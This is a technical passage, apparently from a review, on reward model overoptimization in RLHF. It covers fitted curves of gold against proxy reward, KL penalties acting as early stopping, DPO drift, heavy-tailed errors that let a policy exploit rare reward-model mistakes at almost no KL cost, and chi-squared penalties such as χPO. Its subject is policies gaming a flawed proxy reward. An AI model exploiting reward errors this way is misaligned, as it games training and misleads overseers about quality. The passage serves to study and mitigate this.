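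Some runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Others used best-of-n sampling, which needs no training: the initial policy writes $n$ responses, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the answer. The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. Selection multiplies that response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

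$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 10 responses therefore costs 1.4 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 costs 5.9.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

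### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward $R$ depends on $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in a simple way:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. In both formulas, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly further movement reduces it. The paper writes them as α and β, but they are unrelated to the penalty weights.

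Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak for best-of-n at $d = a/2b$, with a gold reward of $a^2/4b$. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, with a gold reward of $b\,d$. The paper plots the fitted constants but doesn't list their values, so the values below are only illustrative. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 3$, or 9 nats, with a gain of 0.9 standard deviations. Reaching this peak takes about 22,000 samples per prompt. At 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, the gain is already 0.8.

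For reinforcement learning, if $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.01 when $d = e^{1.4} \approx 4.1$, or 16 nats. If a better reward model lowers $b$ to 0.2, the peak moves to $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or 55 nats, and the gain rises to 1.48. Reducing $b$ by one-fifth therefore more than triples the KL distance at which the gain peaks. A developer who used the 55-nat budget with the weaker reward model would end with a gain of 0.74, more than a quarter below that model's peak.

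The experiments suggest that real reward models differ in this way. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across all sizes of reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. So the safe distance seems to depend mainly on the reward model, and a KL target that worked for one reward model may be wrong for another.

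The best-of-n curve is better supported than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to 1,000 samples, then found that it held up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. In the conference version, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) acknowledge that they chose the reinforcement learning form after seeing all the data. That form has infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small movements. They add that a synthetic setup can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The gold model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and this design cannot detect a policy that exploits errors the two models share.

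### The penalty as early stopping

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient of the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalised and unpenalised policies followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. If the penalty steered the policy towards responses that the reward model scores accurately, the penalised policies should have had a higher gold reward at the same KL. A larger coefficient only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve, and stopping an unpenalised run at that point would have given the same gold reward.

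The proxy curves did differ, with penalised policies getting higher proxy reward at a given KL, as one would expect when the objective penalises KL. But their gold reward was no higher, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning runs for this reason.

The researchers warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. In the discussion under leogao's forum post *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they said they were less confident in it than in their other findings because some settings did not produce it. They had, however, also seen it in other environments. They guessed that runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that something goes wrong in the extra steps. If so, the effect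 might disappear with a good enough reward model.

A more recent experiment supports this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, a language model that scores responses, and used a much larger judge as the gold standard. The policies exploited the smaller judge to a similar degree with no KL penalty and with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This comparison does not hold KL fixed, so it tests something slightly different. If a KL penalty works by stopping the policy early, even the strongest penalty tested apparently did not stop it early enough.

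This is consistent with the results of Çağatan and Akgün, whose KL-penalised runs stayed stable while their entropy-only runs overoptimized. A penalty prevents overoptimization if it halts the policy before the peak. It is also more practical than stopping by hand, because the policy settles near some distance and stays there. But the developer still has to find a coefficient that halts the policy in the right place, and the proxy reward doesn't indicate where that is.

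### The same hump with human labels and with DPO

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen true reward rise and then fall, as judged by people, when they trained policies with a range of KL coefficients. The most heavily optimized policies were very far from the initial policy. One had a divergence of 250 nats on summaries of at most 48 tokens, which is more than 5 nats per token, or a typical per-token probability ratio above 180. The experiment had too few policies and labels to fit a curve to this rise and fall.

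The team also used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Since $n$ fixes the KL divergence, a distance from the starting model that was safe with a learned reward model was harmful with ROUGE.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. With a weak KL constraint, models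 often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest at any given $\beta$ and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about equally well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls, and its dependence on $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but cannot confirm the curve's logarithmic term.

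Rafailov and colleagues attribute the drift to DPO's loss, which constrains only the responses that appear in the comparisons. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two equal probability. The data contain two comparisons between those two, and each response was preferred once. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the first two have equal probability. Giving each of them 50% achieves this, but so does giving both 0% and the third response 100%, although no one judged the third. The KL term in DPO's derivation therefore does not guarantee that the trained policy stays near the reference model.

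### How the safe distance grows with data

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how their constants change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, and their derivation also explains where the square root comes from. It rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the response, and any $s > 0$,

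$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \;\le\; \frac{1}{s}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{s f}\big]\Big)$$

Let $f$ be the true reward minus its average under the reference model, and suppose $f$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ under that model. The logarithm on the right is then $s^2\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $s$ to minimize the bound gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. No policy at a given KL distance can raise the average true reward by more than this, however good its reward model is.

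The comparisons impose a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which only some fraction $p$ is relevant to a given prompt. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, rewards are independent, so the labels contain no information about any other response. At best the policy can find the highest reward among roughly $2pM$ Gaussian draws, which grows like the square root of a logarithm. Together the limits give

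$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the second limit is 5.3 nats with 100,000 comparisons, and KL beyond that cannot raise the bound. With a million comparisons, the limit rises by only 2.3 nats, to 7.6, and the largest possible gain rises by about a fifth, from 3.3 to 3.9 standard deviations. They recommend that the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, rather than stay at a fixed target such as the 6 or 10 nats of Ziegler and colleagues.

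To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and they could not statistically distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$ at this size. They could with the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and when they reweighted the samples to approximate the KL-penalised optimum.

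The results are good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly. The evidence for the budget rule is weaker, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The rule also gives a growth rate but no specific value, since nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. All the optimization was done by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, and Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences among the things still to test.

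Their theory also doesn't explain the decline after the peak. Their reward model gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response gets an average score if the data contain no information about it. With such a reward model, the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward for every policy that uses the same data. Increasing the KL distance may then bring no benefit, but it never does harm. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that give some responses high scores without good evidence.

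### Heavy-tailed error

The inequality above bounds the policy's average of any quantity, including the reward model's error. If the error is Gaussian under the reference model with a standard deviation of half a point, then at 8 nats the average error can be at most four standard deviations, or 2 points, higher than under the reference model. This limit is loose, but it tightens as KL falls. It also requires $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{sf}]$ to be finite for some $s$. If the error has a heavy tail, so that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, this expectation is infinite for every $s$ and the inequality gives no bound.

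*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence, so no KL limit above zero bounds the average proxy reward. For any constant $c > 0$, the proof constructs a policy by raising the total probability of all responses that score above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and scaling down the probability of the rest. The high-scoring responses then contribute more than $c$ to the average. As $t$ grows, their contribution stays above $c$ while the KL divergence goes to zero.

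As an example, suppose that the error exceeds any value $t$ above 1 with probability $t^{-2}$, and that the policy raises this probability to $10/t$. The responses above the threshold contribute at least 10 points to the average. Their mean error under this distribution is $2t$, so the actual gain is close to 20. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{10}{t}\log(10\,t) + \Big(1-\frac{10}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-10/t}{1-t^{-2}}$$

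| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty in the second row is about 0.0005 points, against a gain of 20. Replacing the 10 by 1,000 would make the gain a hundred times larger, and a high enough threshold would again make the KL negligible. The policy pays so little because KL weights the logarithm of the probability ratio by how often the policy gives the response, and the logarithm grows far more slowly than $t$. (The chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself, stays near 100 in every row.)

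The policy in the last row is nearly identical to the reference model, so its users would rarely notice any harm. They would also get no benefit, because the proxy reward has risen but the true reward has not. Heavy-tailed errors make the normalising sum $Z(x)$ in the formula for the optimal policy diverge, so the penalised objective has no maximum. A real language model has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice if the errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

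Training might not find one of these policies. Kwa and colleagues say that they are one family of high-scoring policies among others, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They are more worried about a cap on KL, or a controller that holds it at a target. Under either, a policy with rare exploits can get more reward by making them more extreme, and it can offset the extra KL by exploiting less often or by letting its ordinary responses get worse. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, letting the ordinary responses get worse loses a smaller share of it. They argue this informally and did not demonstrate it in training.

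### Light tails and dependent errors

The same paper contains a more favourable theorem. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then, as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound instead of collapsing.

Gao and colleagues had worked out a simple case. If the true reward and the error are independent and Gaussian, then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, a fixed amount of true reward:

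$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of every gain in the reward model's score is real, however hard one optimizes. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" identifies this loss with the first constant in its curves and attributes the decline in true reward, governed by $b$, mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

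Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored up to 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens don't resemble the output of a realistic reference model.

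Sampling rarely reaches extreme values, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed example, where a policy gains a lot of reward with very little KL. Catastrophic exploitation at negligible KL therefore looks unlikely for these two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the space and the tests measured the tails of the reward rather than of the error.

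If tails are light, though, the favourable theorem seems to imply that overoptimization should not occur, yet it does. Kwa and colleagues think this is because error and true reward are not independent, though they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They give an example in which every tail is light and the reward model is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero at every level of quality. True quality is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of average, are scored with noise, and all others are scored exactly. If the noise is large enough, a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from an excellent response. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore leads to responses whose quality is at most 1.

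The assumption that fails is therefore fairly demanding. It requires errors to be unrelated to quality, not just small on average or rarely extreme. There is no particular reason to expect a reward model learned from limited data to meet that condition.

### Movement and error

KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and a harmless change can move them more than a harmful one. Suppose the reference model is evenly split on ten independent two-way wording choices, none of which affects quality. A policy that always picks the same option in each has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but exposes no new reward model errors. If the reference model instead ends its answer at a certain point half the time and the policy always continues, the divergence is only 0.7 nats, but the change increases the reward if the reward model overrates length.

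Reward models do have this kind of bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edits shortened the summary, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Errors like this occur on summaries well within the reference model's normal range, and any KL limit loose enough for useful training would still allow them.

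The relationship between KL distance and reward model error also depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before it overoptimizes. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows roughly with $\log n$. In PPO, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

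Some of the KL distance also comes from the policy's outputs becoming less varied. In the forum discussion, the researchers said entropy typically falls roughly linearly over a training run.

Finally, the error at a given distance changes if the reward model changes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to calculate the effect of retraining the reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points along the way, assuming that the constants stay the same and that distances in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ add up. The policy would end just as far from the reference model, but its gold reward would be higher by $b\,d\log k$. They did not test this prediction.

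*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed proxy without repairing the proxy. That seems right on the evidence so far, though the hedge works only if someone sets the penalty well. For one reward model and one training method, KL distance is a useful scale for locating the peak, but people, or a better judge than the reward model, still have to evaluate the policy's responses at several distances to find it.

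## Chi-squared and other divergences in place of KL

In the heavy-tailed example, a policy could exploit rare errors at almost no cost because KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y|x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]-1$$

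It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Take again the policy that answers only in a manner the reference model uses 1% of the time. Each of its responses is 100 times as probable as under the reference model, so chi-squared is 99, while the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. KL never exceeds $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so a limit on chi-squared also limits KL, but a limit on KL does not limit chi-squared. (Some of the papers below halve this definition, which only rescales the penalty coefficient.)

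### A bound on reward model error

Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response, meaning its score minus the true reward, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error on the reference model's responses. Weighting those responses by the probability ratio turns an average under the reference model into an average under the policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root mean squares of its two factors, then gives

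$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

If the root mean squared error is half a point, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 3 has an average error of at most 1 point, and one with a divergence of 99 has an average error of at most 5. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by having people check the reward model on fresh samples from the reference model, without knowing anything about the policy's responses.

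KL offers no comparable guarantee. Suppose the reward model is exact except on a set of responses with a total probability of one in 100 million under the reference model, where its error is 5,000 points. The root mean squared error is again half a point. A policy that gives these responses one time in 1,000 has an average error of 5 points at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is 100, so the inequality limits the average error to 5.02 points. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, if the set becomes rarer and the errors larger, KL can get arbitrarily close to zero while the average error grows without limit.

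Few reward models make errors of thousands of points, and when errors have a maximum size, limiting KL also limits the average error. But this limit falls only slowly as the reward model improves. Suppose every error is either zero or one point, and the reward model errs on one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses. A policy with a KL divergence of at most 1 nat from the reference model can then have an average error of up to 0.16 points. Reducing the error rate to one in a million cuts the root mean squared error tenfold but lowers this worst case only to 0.095. For policies with a chi-squared divergence of at most 1, the same improvement lowers the worst case from 0.010 to 0.001.

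The bound also requires $\varepsilon$ to be finite. In the heavy-tailed example, chi-squared stayed near 100 while KL went to zero, so a chi-squared penalty would have penalized the exploit. But errors there exceeded $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, which makes the mean squared error infinite. A policy that spread its extra probability over errors of many sizes could still gain without limit at a fixed chi-squared divergence. If the probability falls as $t^{-3}$ instead, the mean squared error is 3 and the bound holds, although KL still gives no bound.

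Even when the bound holds, it can be very loose. In the earlier example of ten harmless wording choices, the policy that always picked the same options had a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is 1,023. A chi-squared penalty would therefore heavily penalize a change that exposes no new errors. The average ratio also multiplies over independent choices. If a policy shifts each token's distribution by a chi-squared divergence of only 0.05, the total for a 200-token response is about 17,000, and the bound allows an average error of 131 times $\varepsilon$.

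### From the bound to a penalty

Write $C(\pi)$ for the average probability ratio, $1+\chi^2$. It measures coverage, since a low value means that the reference model often gives the responses that the policy gives. For any positive $\beta$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)} \;\le\; \beta\, C(\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. The true reward of every policy is therefore at least its proxy reward minus $\beta\,C(\pi)$ minus a constant. Maximising the proxy reward with a chi-squared penalty maximises a lower limit on the true reward, which is a form of pessimism, with the probability ratio standing in for the reward model's uncertainty.

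For any other policy $\pi'$, setting $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C(\pi')})$ ensures that the trained policy's true reward is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi')}$ below that of $\pi'$. The trained policy is then nearly as good as $\pi'$ when $\pi'$ stays on well-covered responses, even if the reward model greatly overrates other responses. The reference model has $C=1$, so training with $\beta=\varepsilon/2$ can lower the true reward by at most $2\varepsilon$. No choice of $\beta$ gives the KL penalty a guarantee of this kind.

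### χPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method, χPO, on this argument. χPO modifies DPO, so it needs no separate reward model. DPO works because the optimal policy's probability ratios reveal the reward of each response. This fails under a pure chi-squared penalty, because the optimal ratio is then a linear function of the reward, cut off at zero. Every response below some reward gets zero probability, so the ratios no longer distinguish one low reward from another.

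Huang and colleagues therefore keep a KL term alongside the chi-squared term. With $z$ for the probability ratio, the optimum now satisfies $r = \beta(z + \log z)$ plus a constant, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the chosen and the rejected response. DPO is the same loss with $\phi(z) = \log z$. The KL term has neither of its usual jobs here. It keeps every probability above zero so that the derivation goes through, and the guarantee is the same for any positive weight on it up to that of the chi-squared term.

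The new function limits the ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The ratios average 1 under the reference model, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, where $\phi$ is at most 1. The values of $\phi$ for any two responses differ by at most $R/\beta$, so $\phi$ never exceeds $1 + R/\beta$. Since $z \le \phi(z)$ for ratios above 1, no ratio exceeds $1 + R/\beta$ either. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the limit is $\exp(R/\beta)$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is 21 for χPO and about 485 million for the KL penalty.

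Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi'$ is at most of the order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the network can represent. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class, so a single badly covered policy can ruin it.

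The proof assumes that the reference model wrote the responses that people compared, that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the reward differences implied by its ratios stay below $V$. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points. The best $\beta$ depends on $C(\pi')$, and Huang and colleagues say they don't know how to choose it from data, though a default that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. They also prove that if preferences don't reduce to scores, for instance because raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

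They illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference model gives a standard answer 50% of the time, a common bad answer 40% of the time, and each of two rare answers 5% of the time. One of the rare answers is the best of the four and the other is worthless. The learner chooses between two reward functions that differ only in which rare answer scores 1 and which scores 0. About 12% of the time, a set of ten comparisons includes neither rare answer, so it can't be used to tell which function is correct. If this happens and training selects the wrong one, the optimal policies at $\beta=0.1$ are as follows.

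| Response | True reward | Learned score | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO makes the standard answer eight times less likely, although the comparisons contain no evidence against it. Several groups have observed that DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses in its training data, and Huang and colleagues give this example to show one way this can happen. χPO still gives the bad answer a quarter of the time but does better than the reference model.

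The comparison somewhat overstates χPO's advantage, though, because equal values of $\beta$ do not mean penalties of equal strength. At $\beta\approx0.55$, DPO's policy would reach an average true reward of 0.34, while χPO's best, at $\beta\approx0.15$, is 0.37. With so few comparisons, the main advantage of χPO is that a badly chosen $\beta$ does less damage. The gap between the tuned methods widens with more data. χPO's shortfall relative to always giving the standard answer shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, while DPO's shrinks exponentially more slowly.

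In small experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarisation comparisons and used GPT-4o to judge its summaries against a baseline. The win rates below are averages over three seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
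| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting, one pass with $\beta=0.05$, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO has a very large advantage when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. But χPO also got worse with longer training. After four passes at $\beta=0.05$, it had lost more than eight points and scored lower than it did with a penalty ten times weaker, which the theory does not predict.

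At the same $\beta$, the χPO policy also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL, so some of its advantage may come simply from a stronger penalty. DPO runs with larger $\beta$ would help settle this, but the experiment tried only these two values. It also covers only one small model and one task, and it trained on fixed comparisons, so no policy searched for responses that a reward model overrates.

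### Chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, did train policies by reinforcement learning against flawed rewards. They start from the observation that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two under a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model, and measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then the gains over the base policy satisfy

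$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

This again follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The proxy is the sum of $\rho$ times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has variance $1-\rho^2$. Moving from the base policy to the new one changes the remainder's average by at most the square root in the formula. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, a proxy gain of up to 1.2 standard deviations does not guarantee any true gain, but a proxy gain of 1.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.75.

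Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the distributions that the penalty compares. Over many steps, an agent's actions affect which situations it meets later, so a policy can choose nearly the same actions as the base policy in every situation and still drift into quite different ones. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state. This divergence can't be calculated exactly, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' experience apart and use its output to estimate the log ratio of the occupancy measures.

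They compared the penalties in five environments. In the RLHF environment, a larger reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one provided the proxy. Each prompt there gets a single response with no later situations, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same. The figures are median true rewards over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Penalty | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
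|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
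| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |

Whether the penalty applies to actions or to occupancy matters more than which divergence it uses. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, every occupancy penalty meaningfully improved on the base policy, but neither action penalty did. Chi-squared beat KL in 8 of the 13 pairings, including all four with penalties on both states and actions, but KL on states did best in the pandemic simulation. In the traffic simulation, results for KL on states varied enormously between seeds, which suggests that at least one run failed badly.

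The RLHF result is the most relevant to language models, but it is weak. Chi-squared led by 0.13 points, less than the 0.27 standard deviation of the KL results across seeds. The chi-squared results were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which agrees with the χPO experiments. This is useful because the theoretically correct coefficient depends on the correlation with a true reward that nobody can observe. The occupancy results should matter more for language models that act over many turns or use tools, where a small change in each action can lead to very different situations.

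### Best-of-n without the decline

Best-of-n sampling also has one setting with two effects, since a larger $n$ makes the sample more likely to include a good response but gives the reward model more chances to make a serious error. The best-of-n probability ratio, $n u^{n-1}$, averages $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$, over the selected responses. The bound above therefore allows the average error to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, although KL grows only with $\log n$.

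Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfall against a comparison policy with coverage $C$ is $C/n + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The first term falls as $n$ grows and the second rises, so the best choice of $n$ leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. They prove that in some cases best-of-n can do no better, whereas an ideal method would achieve a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the ideal method.

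The alternative, called inference-time pessimism, draws $n$ responses and finds a threshold $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{(r-\lambda)/\beta,\,0\}$ average 1 over the sample. These weights are the probability ratios that a chi-squared penalty would produce. The method then goes through the responses in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, so it never accepts one that scores below the threshold. Above the threshold, each extra point of score adds a fixed amount to the weight, whereas under a KL penalty it multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. Increasing $n$ brings the output closer to a fixed policy instead of selecting more extreme scores, so only $\beta$ controls how strongly the method favors high scores.

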